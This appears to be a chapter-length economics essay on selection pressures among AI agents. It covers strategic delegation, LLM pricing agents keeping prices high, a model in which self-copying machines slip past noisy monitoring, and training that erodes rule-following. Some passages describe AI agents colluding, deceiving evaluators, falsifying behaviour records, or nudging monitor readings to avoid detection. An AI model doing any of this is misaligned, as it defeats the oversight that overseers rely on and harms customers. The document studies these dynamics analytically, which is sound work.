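The rival cuts its output by one unit for every two that the aggressive agent adds. The price is 4 − s/3 above cost, so firm 1 earns (4 + 2s/3)(4 − s/3), which is highest when s is 3. Firm 1 then sells 6 units and earns 18, while its rival sells 3 units and earns 9.

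In Fershtman and Judd's model, the owner produces this behaviour by rewarding a mixture of profit and revenue. If a unit costs 6 to make, weighting the two equally has the same effect as setting s to 3. Fershtman and Judd add that an owner could instead hire someone already known to be aggressive. With AI agents, that would mean picking a model with a reputation for hard bargaining.

The rival's owner can do the same. If her agent values each sale at s₂, firm 1's owner does best with s₁ = 3 − s₂/4, so both settle at 2.4. Each firm then sells 4.8 and earns 11.52.

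| Agents | Output | Profit | Customers' gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both want only profit | 4 and 4 | 16 and 16 | 32 |
| One also values sales | 6 and 3 | 18 and 9 | 40.5 |
| Both also value sales | 4.8 and 4.8 | 11.52 and 11.52 | 46.1 |

Customers' gain is the most they would have paid for the goods minus what they did pay. When both owners use sales-seeking agents, the owners together lose 9 and customers gain 14. Yet neither owner would profit from being the only one to return to a profit-seeking agent, because that owner would earn only 10.24.

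In *The bargaining-sales-delegation game*, Fanti, Gori and Sodini call this situation a prisoner's dilemma and show that it can disappear if managers bargain with owners over their contracts. AI agents do not normally negotiate their instructions, so this solution may not be available to them. Fershtman and Judd consider another solution, in which each owner orders her agent to sell exactly 4. Neither rival could then gain by being aggressive, and both would earn 16. But an owner often delegates because the agent can see changes in demand that she cannot, and a fixed order prevents the agent from responding to them.

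The incentive to use an aggressive agent depends on the number of firms. If n firms face the same demand and costs, each owner's best choice is s = 12(n − 1)/(n² + 1). This is zero for a monopolist, 2.4 with two or three firms, 1.07 with ten and 0.12 with a hundred. Strategic delegation matters mainly in markets with few sellers.

### What the rival has to know

Firm 1 earns 18 only because its rival cuts output to 3. If the rival mistakes the aggressive agent for an ordinary profit-seeker, it keeps selling 4. The aggressive agent's best response is to sell 5.5, and its owner earns 13.75, less than the 16 she would have earned with a loyal agent.

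The rival can discover the difference without reading the agent's instructions. If it observes sales of 5.5, it cuts its own output to 3.25. The aggressive agent then raises its output to about 5.9, and after a few more adjustments the firms' outputs are close to 6 and 3. Fershtman and Judd likewise expect managers to learn each other's incentives through repeated competition.

But the owner then has a reason to change agents again. With the rival selling 3, a profit-seeking agent would sell 4.5 and earn her 20.25. If she could make the change secretly, the rival would have no reason to expect the aggressive agent to stay, so it would stop holding back and she would lose her advantage.

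Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, asked whether a contract that outsiders cannot see can still commit an agent. He found that it cannot if everyone knows that some contract solves the ordinary agency problems and that principal and agent have the same preferences over income and effort. Otherwise, a hidden contract may still work as a commitment. There is some evidence that disclosure matters for human managers. When a new rule forced public companies to publish details of executive pay, large companies that compete in quantities began to reward revenue, but smaller companies and those that compete on price did not.

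An AI agent's prompt is a poor commitment, because a firm can publish one version and run another an hour later. An agent whose instructions the firm cannot change would be a stronger one. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* treats an agent with irreversible instructions as a device that commits its principal to a course of action. In the duopoly, firm 1's owner earns 18 a period if she cannot reset the agent and 16 if she can. Competition can therefore reward an owner for giving up control over her agent, which leaves her unable to correct it if circumstances change.

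Agency loss also becomes a misleading guide. An auditor who took the rival's output of 3 as given would find that the aggressive agent earned 18 when 20.25 was possible, a loss of 2.25. But if the owner responded by openly replacing the agent with a perfectly loyal one, her profit would fall to 16.

### Softer agents in price competition

The best kind of agent changes when firms compete by setting prices. Suppose the products are similar but not identical, and each firm's sales are 12 minus twice its own margin plus its rival's margin. A firm's margin is its price minus its unit cost. If m₁ and m₂ are the margins, firm 1's profit is

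m₁ · (12 − 2m₁ + m₂),

and a profit-seeking agent's best choice is m₁ = 3 + m₂/4. With two such agents, both margins are 4, and each firm sells 8 and earns 32.

When firms compete on price, each charges more if it expects its rival to charge more, whereas in the quantity example each sells less if it expects its rival to sell more. An owner therefore benefits from an agent that is visibly reluctant to cut prices, because the rival's agent can then raise its own price without losing as many customers. In Fershtman and Judd's model, the owner creates this reluctance by giving the agent an objective that puts extra weight on profit and a negative weight on sales.

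In the example, the best agent for firm 1 behaves as if each sale cost about 0.54 more than it does. It sets a margin of 4.29, the rival follows with 4.07, and firm 1's profit rises from 32 to 32.1. If both owners choose soft agents, the margins rise to 4.36 and each firm earns 33.3. Owners are better off and customers worse off, the reverse of the quantity example. Sklivas (1987) likewise concluded in *The Strategic Choice of Managerial Incentives* that delegation moves firms that choose quantities towards perfect competition and firms that choose prices towards collusion.

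Both cases occur in business, sometimes within one firm. An agent that rents warehouses or orders stock for a season commits the firm to a quantity, while one that reprices goods every hour competes on price. The owner might want an aggressive buying agent and a restrained pricing agent, though she wants only profit from both.

### Survival by relative profit

The owners in these examples choose agents deliberately. Selection can also favour agents that do not maximise profit, even if rivals never learn the agents' aims. Schaffer (1989), in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*, pointed out that a firm with market power can outlast its competitors by harming them more than it harms itself, which he called spiteful behaviour.

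Suppose both firms in the quantity example sell 4, and then one raises its output to 5. The price is now 3 above cost, so the larger firm earns 15, which is 1 less than before, and its rival earns 12, which is 4 less. If the market removes the less profitable firm, or that firm copies its rival's agent, the agent that sells 5 becomes more common.

The same thing happens at higher outputs. Both firms receive the same price, so as long as that price is above cost, the one that sells more earns more. This can also be seen from the difference between their profits, which is

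(12q₁ − q₁²) − (12q₂ − q₂²).

Firm 1 maximises this difference by selling 6, whatever its rival does. When both sell 6, the price equals the cost and neither makes any profit. If one firm cut back to 5, it would earn 5 but its rival would earn 6, so selection would still favour the firm that sold more. Customers' gain is 72, up from 32 when both agents maximise profit.

In the price example, selection on relative profit reduces both margins from 4 to 3 and each firm's profit from 32 to 27. Soft agents do badly under this kind of selection because they can raise a rival's profit more than their owner's. The first owner to choose one increased her profit from 32 to 32.1, but the rival firm, which raised its price less, earned 33.2.

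The result depends on which firms the selection process compares. Suppose there are thousands of separate duopolies, and firms copy the agents with the highest profits anywhere. Most agents sell 4 and earn 16. A rare agent that sells 5 against a rival that sells 4 earns only 15, so it does not spread. Its overproduction cannot harm firms in other markets. *Optimality and natural selection in markets*, by Blume and Easley (2002), finds that selection favours profit-maximising firms in its model, although the market may still not behave as standard theory predicts.

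A company may therefore end up with more aggressive agents if it compares their earnings with those of its nearest competitor than if it compares them with earnings across the economy. Vending-Bench Arena, the contest between simulated shopkeepers, tests relative profit, since an agent can win by making its competitors poorer.

### When aims evolve

Economists have also studied selection on agents' aims instead of their actions. In the approach Güth and Yaari introduced in 1992, agents act on their own aims, but the number of copies of each agent depends on what it earns. An agent that wants high sales for their own sake may still spread because that aim makes it profitable.

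Suppose again that there are many separate duopolies and that agents can see each other's aims. If all agents value each sale at s = 2.4, no agent with a different s earns more against them. This sales bonus is then evolutionarily stable among agents of this kind, even though none of the owners would have chosen it for the market as a whole.

Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007), in *What to maximize if you must*, show that this result extends beyond the duopoly. In almost every game in their framework, some distortion of a player's aims raises its earnings when others can see the distortion. Selection based on earnings then does not produce a population of players who aim only to maximise earnings.

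With a small distortion, such as s = 0.3, firm 1 sells 4.2 instead of 4. If its rival still sold 4, firm 1 would earn 15.96, only 0.04 less than before, because profit changes very little near its maximum. But the rival cuts its output to 3.9, which adds 0.42 to firm 1's profit and brings it to 16.38. A small change in the agent's aims directly reduces the firm's profit very little, and the rival's reaction usually adds more than this loss.

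Heifetz and colleagues' result does not mean that every misaligned agent helps its owner. A purchasing agent that merely fails to pay suppliers, for example, has no strategic value. Where slight hostility towards rivals is profitable, slight kindness usually loses money, and a large distortion in either direction can too. The proof also assumes that players can vary their actions by small amounts, as firms can with prices and quantities.

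*Evolution of Preferences* (Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya, 2007) reaches a different conclusion about selection when aims are visible: a stable outcome must be efficient, meaning that the players could not do better together. The sales bonus of 2.4 is not efficient, because if the two firms sold 3 each, they would each earn 18 instead of 11.52. It was stable only because the competing agents had other fixed values of s.

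A more flexible agent that could recognise its own type could enter that population. It would sell 4.8 against an ordinary agent, earning the same 11.52, but only 3 against another of its own type, which would earn both of them more. Such agents would therefore spread. The outcome would be efficient only for the sellers. Customers' gain would fall from 46 to 18 because the sellers would in effect have formed a cartel. Copies of the same AI model might be able to recognise one another if they behave distinctively or can exchange messages.

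When players cannot see each other's aims, Dekel and colleagues find that in any stable outcome, each player's action is a best response to the others'. In the duopoly, both firms go back to selling 4.

Partial visibility is harder to analyse. Dekel and colleagues found that an outcome that is stable when aims are hidden can become unstable if players learn an opponent's aims for certain, even very rarely. Pardo (2017), in *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"*, showed that such outcomes remain stable if the information is almost uninformative, however often players receive it. For AI agents, an occasional leak of a complete and accurate prompt might therefore matter more than constant vague impressions. Heifetz and colleagues also give an example in which distorted aims survive although players observe them imperfectly.

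*Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* examines how complexity affects selection for agents that care about others' results as well as their own. In a single game, when complicated strategies are penalised, selection favours an agent that always takes the same action. Across many games, one general aim can be simpler than a separate rule for each game, and agents that care about others can again be stable. General-purpose AI agents work in many settings, so their aims may depend more on average results across those settings than on any one market.

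### Pricing agents and high prices

Most of the evidence on pricing concerns agents that do share their owners' aim of earning money. These agents can reach high prices in a different way, by punishing price cuts when they compete repeatedly.

If both firms in the price example set a margin of 6, each earns 36. One firm could cut its margin to 4.5 and earn 40.5 for one period, a gain of 4.5. But if its rival then returned permanently to a margin of 4, the first firm could earn at most 32 in every later period, 4 less than before. If income a period later is worth 95 per cent as much as income today, those losses are worth 76 today, far more than the gain. The threat of a price war is therefore enough to keep prices high without an explicit agreement.

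Calvano and colleagues showed in 2020 that simple learning algorithms can discover such threats on their own. In their simulated market, competing pricing algorithms learned by trial and error which prices brought the most profit. The algorithms could not communicate, but they learned to charge more than the competitive price. When one cut its price, the other responded with a period of low prices, and then both gradually raised their prices back to the earlier level. The learning took hundreds of thousands of simulated periods, so it was doubtful that the same effect would appear in real markets.

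Language models need no such training. In a paper first circulated in 2024, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had language models set prices for competing firms, and the models quickly reached prices above the competitive level. Small differences in the prompts had large effects on prices. Agents whose prompt included a reminder that undercutting a competitor usually brings more sales set lower prices than agents whose prompt put more emphasis on long-run profit.

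A firm could therefore make its pricing agent compete less aggressively by changing a sentence in its prompt, without mentioning collusion. If competitors could detect the change, the firm would have a reason to make it, as in strategic delegation. The experiments show that agents can keep prices high, but not whether firms would choose them for this, because owners could not choose agents in response to each other.

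The price collusion among the vending agents is surprising in a contest that only one of them can win, because an agreement that raises every balance by the same amount leaves the ranking unchanged. Perhaps the agents were trying to make money regardless of rank, or aimed to gain more from the agreement than their rivals. Either way, selection on relative profit could not undo the collusion, because nobody was copying the winners.

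### Control and cooperation in delegation games

How well a group of principals does depends on how well each agent serves its own principal and how well the agents deal with each other. Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024), in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, call the first control and the second cooperation. Each can fail because of the agents' preferences or their abilities. For example, a self-driving car might take the wrong road because it does not share its passenger's taste for scenery, or because it cannot work out which road is quicker.

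In an example from Sourbut and colleagues, two self-driving cars can each take a motorway, worth 6, or a beach road, worth 2. If both take the motorway, congestion reduces its value to 3 for each. Each car does best on the motorway whatever the other does, so both take it and get 3. They would average 4 if one of them took the beach road. If each car's aims match its passenger's exactly, there is no failure of control, but the passengers still get 1 less on average than they could. Sourbut and colleagues prove that in some games such losses can be arbitrarily close to the worst possible, even though every agent serves its principal perfectly.

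Sourbut and colleagues also simulated small random games, varying one factor at a time. Principals did better when agents shared their preferences, when agents' preferences were more like one another's, and when agents were more capable, individually or as a group. Preferences mattered more than ability in these games, though the researchers suggest this was because coordination is easy in small games.

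In the duopoly, when firm 1 replaces its loyal agent with one that values sales, its control gets worse but its profit rises from 16 to 18. The two owners' combined profit falls from 32 to 27. Better control of every agent would therefore help the owners as a group, but a single owner may not want better control of its own agent.

Sourbut and colleagues measure success by the principals' average welfare. In the duopoly, this makes a cartel look like successful cooperation, because the customers are not principals. An AI developer that trained agents to cooperate would have to decide whose interests count. Otherwise, the ability that keeps cars off a congested road could also help sellers raise prices.

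### Delegation as commitment to a shared goal

A commitment can also help everyone in a group. In a collective-risk game, the players must contribute enough to reach a common target or risk losing what they have kept. Suppose six people start with 40 units each and need to contribute 120 between them. If they fail, each has a 90 per cent chance of losing whatever they kept. Someone who contributes 20 to a successful group keeps 20, whereas someone who contributes nothing to a group that fails keeps 4 on average. But a player who expects the others to cover the shortfall is tempted to contribute less.

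In experiments by Fernández Domingos and colleagues, people played such a game through artificial agents that they either picked from a set or programmed themselves. Han and colleagues report in their 2026 review that both forms of delegation significantly increased the share of groups that reached the target, probably because players had to choose a strategy beforehand and could not abandon it in anger or disappointment when others contributed little. Even when players could revise their programs between games, they kept aiming for the target, and a bad first round affected them less than it affected people who played for themselves.

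These agents helped because they carried out a plan that their principals might have given up, and they did not need aims of their own to do this. The aggressive agent in the duopoly similarly keeps selling when its owner would rather cut back. But the commitment in the collective-risk game protected the whole group, while firm 1's commitment took profit from its rival.

But the gains were very unequal, and most participants said they would rather have played for themselves. An agent that always contributes may secure the target while others benefit from its contributions. Han and colleagues also describe experiments in which people cooperated less with artificial agents than with humans and were keen to exploit them. Visibility can therefore hurt a cooperative agent, although it helps an aggressive one. A commitment to contribute only if others do would be harder to exploit, if the other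 players understand it.

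## A market model in which self-copying machines displace useful ones

An owner can profit from an aggressive agent when rivals know the agent's goals. In another economic model, the outcome depends on how much buyers know. In *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, Ely and Szentes (2024) ask whether market prices can restrain machines that use their output to copy themselves instead of making goods for people. They conclude that prices can do this if buyers understand each machine's code perfectly. If buyers' knowledge is even slightly imperfect, people consume nothing in the model's only stable equilibrium.

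### How the economy works

Each firm in the model runs one machine, which turns electricity into output. A unit of output can become either a new machine or a unit of consumer goods. The firm decides only how much electricity to buy. It can unplug the machine by buying none, but it cannot change the software, which determines how much output goes to each use.

A single number, h, describes the software. A machine makes copies of itself until it has made h of them, then uses any remaining output for consumer goods. Each copy has the same software as the original. A machine lasts one round, so a type that makes one copy per machine keeps a constant population. The model literally describes robots that build robots, but Ely and Szentes also have in mind AI systems that help train other AI systems.

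The paper contains no numerical example, so the figures in this one, and all the calculations that follow from it, are not from Ely and Szentes. Suppose a machine that receives e units of electricity produces

f(e) = 4e / (1 + e),

and the whole economy has one unit of electricity. This function is only illustrative and does not meet all the paper's conditions. One of them is that the first trickle of electricity must be infinitely productive, whereas here it yields output at a rate of 4 per unit.

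If H machines share the electricity equally, they produce 4H / (H + 1) units in total. Replacing the machines takes H units, and people can consume the rest. Consumption is highest with one machine, which produces 2 units, one as a copy of itself and one as consumer goods. With two machines, output rises to 2.67, but replacing the machines takes 2, so people get only 0.67. With three machines, replacement takes the entire output of 3.

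In the efficient economy, a machine, a unit of electricity and a unit of goods each cost 1. The firm spends 2 on its machine and electricity and earns 2 from the copy and the goods, so it breaks even.

In the bad equilibrium, there are three machines whose software would turn any amount of electricity into copies. Each receives a third of a unit of electricity, just enough for one copy. Machines and electricity are both free because nobody can use them to make anything people want.

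### When buyers can read the code

Suppose a machine appears in the efficient economy that uses one unit of electricity to make 1.2 copies of itself and 0.8 units of goods. If the copies sell for 1 each, its owner still earns 2 and has no reason to unplug it. The number of these machines then grows by 20 per cent a round, even though everyone can read their code.

If buyers pay nothing for machines that make more than one copy, the owner earns only 0.8 from the goods. The electricity costs 1, so the owner does better by unplugging the machine, and the type disappears. The low price of the copies protects people, and visible code makes that price possible by letting buyers tell one type of machine from another.

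Both sets of prices satisfy the paper's definition of a market equilibrium. Ely and Szentes prove that stable prices exist when code is visible. They don't prove that a market will reach those prices, but there is a reason to expect it to. The price of the 1.2 machine stays at 1 only while every buyer expects every later buyer to pay 1. Suppose buyers instead think they can resell copies at 0.9. The machine then brings in 0.8 from goods and 1.08 from copies, which leaves 0.88 after paying for electricity, so nobody will pay more than 0.88 for it. Buyers who expect a resale price of 0.88 will pay at most 0.856, and so on until the price reaches zero.

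### When buyers cannot read the code

If nobody can tell machines apart, they all sell at the same price and receive the same amount of electricity. The type that makes 1.2 copies then grows by 20 per cent a round, whatever the price. It would go from 1 per cent of machines to half in about 25 rounds. Since any type that makes more than one copy can invade, the efficient equilibrium is unstable.

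The bad equilibrium passes the same test. If someone introduces a few useful machines, which would copy themselves only once, firms give each of them a third of a unit of electricity, the same as every other machine. This is enough to make one copy but no goods, so the useful machines neither disappear nor spread, and nobody benefits from them.

Hadfield and Koh describe this result as a stark failure of the first welfare theorem, which holds that competitive markets reach efficient outcomes. The theorem holds even if buyers and sellers are selfish, because prices reward them for making what others want. In this economy prices cannot do this, because a machine that makes goods costs the same as one that does not.

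The argument relies on firms treating all machines alike. In the bad equilibrium, electricity is free, so a firm could give each of its machines a full unit at no cost and see which ones make goods. If the firm could keep the copies of a useful machine for its own use, it would have a profitable business. Firms in the model do not track copies in this way, although companies that use AI agents routinely do.

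### A noisy signal

Ely and Szentes regard a third case as the most realistic, in which buyers cannot predict what a machine will do but have some information about what its parent did. Whenever a machine makes copies, the market sees a reading equal to the number of copies plus a random error of at most *a* in either direction. An ordinary machine makes one copy, so its reading lies between 1 − *a* and 1 + *a*. If a reading is above 1 + *a*, the machine must have made more than one copy.

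How fast an invader spreads depends on what happens to copies with such a reading. Ely and Szentes assume the worst for the invader, which is that all of these copies are lost. Copies with a possible reading receive the same electricity as any other machine, because nothing distinguishes them from ordinary ones. If G(x) is the probability that the error is no more than x, an invader that makes h copies multiplies each round by at least

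h · G(1 + a − h).

This is 1 when h is 1, as it should be for an ordinary machine. To see whether a slightly higher h helps the invader, Ely and Szentes calculate the slope of the expression,

G(1 + a − h) − h · g(1 + a − h),

where g is the density of the error, which measures how likely errors of about a given size are. The first term is the gain from making more copies and the second is the loss from more frequent detection. As h approaches 1, the first term approaches 1. The second approaches g(a), the density at the very edge of the error's range, which is zero because the paper assumes that the density has no jumps. The slope is therefore positive, so some machine that makes slightly more than one copy can invade. This holds for any a above zero, so greater accuracy never makes the efficient economy stable.

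For example, suppose a is 0.1 and the error has a triangular distribution, in which zero is the most likely error and the density falls in a straight line to zero at 0.1 either way. The chance of a reading above 1.1 is then 50(h − 1)², and the results for different invaders are:

| Copies per machine | Chance of an impossible reading | Growth per round |
|---|---|---|
| 1.005 | 0.1% | +0.4% |
| 1.01 | 0.5% | +0.5% |
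| 1.02 | 2% | −0.04% |
| 1.05 | 12.5% | −8% |

A machine that makes 1.05 copies gets caught often enough for its type to die out. One that makes 1.01 copies gains 1 per cent from the extra copies and loses only half a per cent to detection, so its type spreads. These figures assume that buyers respond as harshly as possible to impossible readings. If buyers only paid a little less for machines with such readings, larger deviations might spread too.

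### How quickly the invaders spread

The theorem's conclusion is the same for very small and very large errors, but the invasion is much slower when errors are small. With triangular noise, the fastest-growing invader makes about a² more copies than an ordinary machine, and its type grows by about a²/2 per round. Halving the error therefore makes the invasion take about four times as long.

If its advantage lasts, the fastest invader needs about 930 rounds to grow from 1 per cent of machines to half when the error is up to 0.1, and about 92,000 rounds when the error is up to 0.01. If a round takes a week, that is about 18 years and nearly 1,800 years respectively. Better monitoring cannot make the efficient economy stable in the model, but it could make it last longer than people usually plan for.

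### Noise with a sharp edge

The proof needs the density of the error to fall to zero at the edge of its range. Suppose instead that all errors between −a and a are equally likely. The density at the edge is then 1/(2a), and the slope at h = 1 is

1 − 1/(2a).

This is negative whenever a is below 0.5, so the step in the argument that shows the efficient economy is unstable fails. With a at 0.1, a machine that makes 1.01 copies has a 5 per cent chance of an impossible reading. If firms unplug every machine with such a reading, its type shrinks by 4 per cent a round, and types that deviate further shrink faster. The efficient economy is then stable even though monitoring is imperfect.

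The two kinds of noise differ in how often an ordinary machine has a reading close to the limit. Only 0.5 per cent of its readings fall between 1.09 and 1.1 with triangular noise, compared with 5 per cent with uniform noise, so an extra 0.01 copies pushes few readings over the limit when the noise is triangular. Errors that add up from many small causes usually become rarer towards the extremes, which supports the assumption Ely and Szentes make. But their result depends on the shape of the noise as well as its existence.

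### After the first invasion

Ely and Szentes show where the economy could settle, but not how it would get there. The first invader does little damage by itself. If firms can discard surplus machines at no cost and every machine makes h copies, the most that people can consume in the example is (2 − √h)². This is 0.99 when machines make 1.01 copies, 0.82 when they make 1.2, 0.34 when they make 2, and zero when they make 4.

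How far the economy declines depends on whether buyers' standards change. If buyers always refuse machines with a reading above 1.1, the type that makes about 1.01 copies grows fastest, and a type that makes more copies cannot displace it. People then lose about 1 per cent of their consumption, and the decline stops.

But once 1.01 copies are normal, readings of up to 1.11 are normal too. A machine with a reading of 1.105 is no worse than the others on sale, so a buyer gains nothing by refusing it. If buyers accept it, a type that makes 1.02 copies can invade, and the limit rises again. Halving consumption would take roughly 90 such invasions, each slower than the last. A fixed standard would protect people at little cost, but no single buyer has a reason to keep to it.

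Buyers could also combine readings. In the model, each machine's price depends on one reading, but a lineage of hundreds of machines produces hundreds of readings. The average of 400 readings with triangular noise of up to 0.1 typically lies within 0.002 of the true figure, so an excess of 0.01 would stand out. A lineage with a smaller excess could avoid detection for longer, but it would grow more slowly. However, Hadfield and Koh warn that AI agents might erase or falsify records of their behaviour.

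In the model, errors in the readings are random and machines cannot affect them. Even a small ability to influence readings would make a large difference. If the machine that makes 1.05 copies could lower its reading by 0.04, it would be as hard to detect as one that makes 1.01, and its type would grow by 4.5 per cent a round instead of shrinking by 8 per cent.

Marginal Revolution's *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a blog post about an earlier draft, suggests that rising production costs might stop the machines from reproducing indefinitely. The model already includes such a limit, because machines become less productive as more of them share the electricity. This limits the number of machines but does not help the useful type, because firms that cannot tell the types apart give both the same electricity. The post also suggests offering the machines better contracts.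 But the machines in the model do not respond to rewards, so a contract would have to be with the firm that sells them.

### Reprogramming and imperfect copies

The result also depends on firms being unable to reprogram their machines. An owner might not want to at first, because when machines and goods are both priced at 1, a machine that makes 1.2 copies and 0.8 units of goods earns as much as an ordinary one. But as surplus machines pile up, their price should fall. At a price of 0.9, resetting the machine to make one copy and one unit of goods would earn its owner an extra 0.02 a round, and at a price of zero it would earn an extra 0.2. Owners who could reset their machines cheaply would begin to do so before consumption collapsed. Firms can already rewrite their AI agents' prompts, though they often can't change the underlying model.

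Ely and Szentes also assume that each copy inherits its parent's code exactly. With triangular noise of up to 0.1, the fastest invader grows by only 0.5 per cent a round. If more than about one in 200 of its copies were ordinary machines instead, its numbers would fall. Copying errors could also turn ordinary machines into invaders, so the outcome depends on which kind of error is more common.

AI systems that design their successors might not copy themselves. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models systems whose descendants may have little in common with them after one generation. A system's fitness is the amount of computing power that people give its descendants. A system that does well may still design poor successors, so fitness need not rise over time and can fall to zero.

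Harris proves that fitness does approach the highest level the lineage can reach under two further conditions. Fitness must have an upper limit, and every system must have at least some minimum chance of starting a line of descendants just like itself. These conditions are sufficient but perhaps not necessary. The result suggests that the steady growth of Ely and Szentes's invaders depends on faithful copying, and that a small advantage might not last if machines redesigned themselves each round.

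Redesign does not remove the danger, because selection in Harris's model favours deception as well as real ability if deceiving human evaluators adds to a system's fitness. Harris suggests allocating computing power by objective performance on a well-defined task instead of by human judgment. That might work for a task such as sorting data, but buyers in Ely and Szentes's economy already have an objective measurement, and a small error in it is enough to let invaders in.

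### Visibility to rivals and to buyers

In the duopoly, an agent that did not share its owner's aims could do better when its own aims were visible, because the rival responded by producing less. Visible code instead protects the machines that serve people in Ely and Szentes's economy, because buyers pay less when they can see that a machine copies itself too much.

The same agent can face both responses. Suppose a sales agent cares more about closing deals than its owner does. If only rivals know this, they may stop competing with it for some customers, and firms will copy the agent. But firms will drop it if only customers know, since they may go elsewhere to avoid the pressure. If a firm published the agent's instructions, both groups would know, and the outcome would depend on which response was stronger. A firm that showed the instructions to customers in confidence would face only the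 customers' response.

Other agents can be observers too. Hadfield and Koh point out that AI agents might be able to read each other's source code, and cite a 2004 result that this can sustain cooperation even in a prisoner's dilemma played only once. People would benefit if agents cooperated in refusing to deal with harmful agents, but not if sellers' agents formed a cartel.

*Interactive Alignment* (Chassang, 2026) tests the first possibility in a simulated economy that people no longer control. AI agents run farms that grow either barley or hops, and they must trade with each other to make beer. They can give beer to people or use it to acquire more farms, so generous farms expand more slowly. Each agent follows a constitution, a short list of written principles that new farms inherit and that a language model revises every round. Trading partners can read each other's constitutions before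 agreeing to a deal.

Each simulation had 100 farms and ran for 100 rounds, with ten runs for each starting constitution. When the constitution only required agents to return at least half of their beer, people received 14 per cent of the beer produced. When agents also had to refuse partners who did not commit to returning at least 40 per cent, people received 22 per cent. A further rule against partners who were not selective about their own partners raised this to 27 per cent.

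Because of these refusals, agents under the strictest constitution produced about a quarter less beer than under the simplest one, and people received hardly more than under the constitution with one trading rule. Under all three constitutions, sharing fell to about 6 per cent by the last 20 rounds. A version that relaxed its restrictions when sharing was low did better, with sharing at 33 per cent over the whole run, but sharing still declined. Visible principles therefore delayed the drift towards selfish agents but did not stop it.

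Chassang argues that the visibility of an AI system's aims is a design choice, whereas in animals it depends on biology. But designers may not fully control it. In *Coevolution of deception and preferences (2020)*, players' abilities to detect others' aims and conceal their own evolve along with the aims themselves.

Publishing a constitution also does not guarantee that an agent will follow it. Chassang notes that it may be hard to check whether an agent applies its constitution to every important decision, especially if firms want to protect trade secrets. In that case, a published constitution gives a buyer something closer to Ely and Szentes's noisy reading than to fully visible code.

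## Conditions under which selection favours agents that serve people

In Ely and Szentes's economy nothing breaks down, so a machine that makes slightly more copies of itself gains a little in every round. Real AI agents do break down, and agents of one lineage can break down together because they share a model, a supplier of computing power or a security flaw. Someone then has to repair and restart them. If people mainly repair and restart the agents that have served them well, selection can favour agents that serve people, even though serving people slows an agent's copying the rest of the time.

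### Growth that compounds

A lineage that doubles nine times and then loses everything dies out, even if its average growth was high. In *Alignment by Socialization*, Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026) apply this to an agent that must sometimes choose between finishing its task and following a rule of conduct. For example, someone may urgently ask an assistant for a document they have no right to see.

In each generation, the environment rewards one of the two choices, and it is the same one for every copy. Copies that made this choice each leave m copies, and the others leave none. Suppose the environment rewards the task in 80 per cent of generations and good conduct in the other 20 per cent. If a share f of the copies chooses the task, the lineage grows by a factor of m · f in a task generation and m · (1 − f) in a conduct generation. Its long-run growth rate is the average of the logarithms,

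ln m + 0.8 · ln f + 0.2 · ln(1 − f),

which is highest when f is 0.8. The table shows the results when m is 2, over five generations of which four reward the task:

| Copies that choose the task | Lineage's size after five generations (start = 1) | How often a copy earns a reward |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 | 50% |
| 80% | 2.6 | 68% |
| 90% | 2.1 | 74% |
| 99% | 0.3 | 79% |
| 100% | 0 | 80% |

A copy in the fastest-growing lineage earns a reward only 68 per cent of the time. A firm that ran a single copy and looked at its recent record would prefer the agent that always chooses the task. But a lineage of such agents disappears in the first conduct generation, which comes after five generations on average.

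This result holds only if the copies share the risk. If each copy served a different customer with independent wishes, 80 per cent of the copies that chose the task would earn a reward in every generation, and always choosing the task would be best for the lineage too. If the copies share the risk in half of all generations, the lineage does best when 88 per cent of them choose the task.

Breaking a rule must also leave an agent with almost no copies in the next generation. If copies that break a rule in a conduct generation leave a tenth as many copies as they otherwise would, the best share rises from 80 to 89 per cent. If they leave a fifth as many, selection favours agents that always choose the task. A commercial agent that breaks a rule may lose a contract but keep most of its customers, and selection would then do little to favour good behaviour.

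### Fixed weights and learned conduct

How often people reward the task depends on the situation, and designers rarely know the frequencies in advance. Brennan and colleagues compared three kinds of agent in a simulated environment with 144 situations, which differed in how valuable the task was and how serious it was to break the rule. In 60 of these situations, people never rewarded the task.

An agent that always chooses the task does best when training rewards only finished tasks, but among people its lineage lasts an average of 1.6 generations.

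The next agent gives fixed weights to the task and the rule, and is more likely to choose whichever scores higher. Its weakness is that a valuable enough task outweighs any rule. With the best possible weights, the agent broke the rule more often than not when the seriousness of a breach was 2.5 and the task was worth more than 3.4. Its lineage grew about 7 per cent less per generation than the best possible lineage.

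The third agent learns from experience. If it has met a situation n times and people rewarded the task in k of them, it chooses the task with probability

(1 + k) / (2 + n).

The value of the task does not appear in this formula, so a more tempting task does not change the agent's behaviour. After 20,000 generations, the agent's lineage grew only about half a per cent less per generation than the best possible one. But it needed about 1,260 generations to overtake the agent with the best fixed weights. In a situation it has never met, it chooses the task half the time. The comparison covers only one simple kind of fixed weighting, and Brennan and colleagues do not claim that learning is better in general.

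### How later training erodes conduct

An agent can lose a rule it has learned. Suppose people have rewarded good conduct in all 100 of an agent's encounters with a situation, so that it breaks the rule about 1 per cent of the time. Its developer then trains it with an automatic scorer that checks only whether the task is finished. After n encounters scored this way, the agent breaks the rule with probability (1 + n) / (102 + n), which reaches one half when n is 100.

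The first violation comes much sooner. If someone checks one randomly chosen copy at each exposure, a violation is more likely than not within 12 exposures. After 1,000 encounters with people instead of 100, reaching one half takes 1,000 exposures, but a violation is more likely than not within 37. Checking 100 copies each time would reduce that to four.

An agent that forgets older experience is easier to change. If each new experience moves its behaviour a tenth of the way towards what was just rewarded, seven rewards for breaking the rule are enough to make it break the rule at least half the time, however long it had learned from people.

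Brennan and colleagues also trained small neural networks in the same environment. After about 21 task-only exposures per situation, a network that kept training on its whole history broke the rules 12 per cent of the time. Similar networks that trained only on the newest example broke them more than 97 per cent of the time after three or four exposures. These networks learned to predict which action people would reward. Others learned from the rewards for their own actions, which is closer to how developers use reinforcement learning. They moved towards always choosing whichever action was rewarded more often, which in the model eventually wipes out the lineage. Nobody has yet shown that large language models behave the same way.

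A developer could give an agent a prohibition that no later training can change. This works if people never want the forbidden action. If they want it in 5 per cent of cases, the agent's lineage lasts only 20 encounters on average. An agent also learns only what its environment rewards, so it will learn the wrong conduct if people reward it.

### Serving people as insurance

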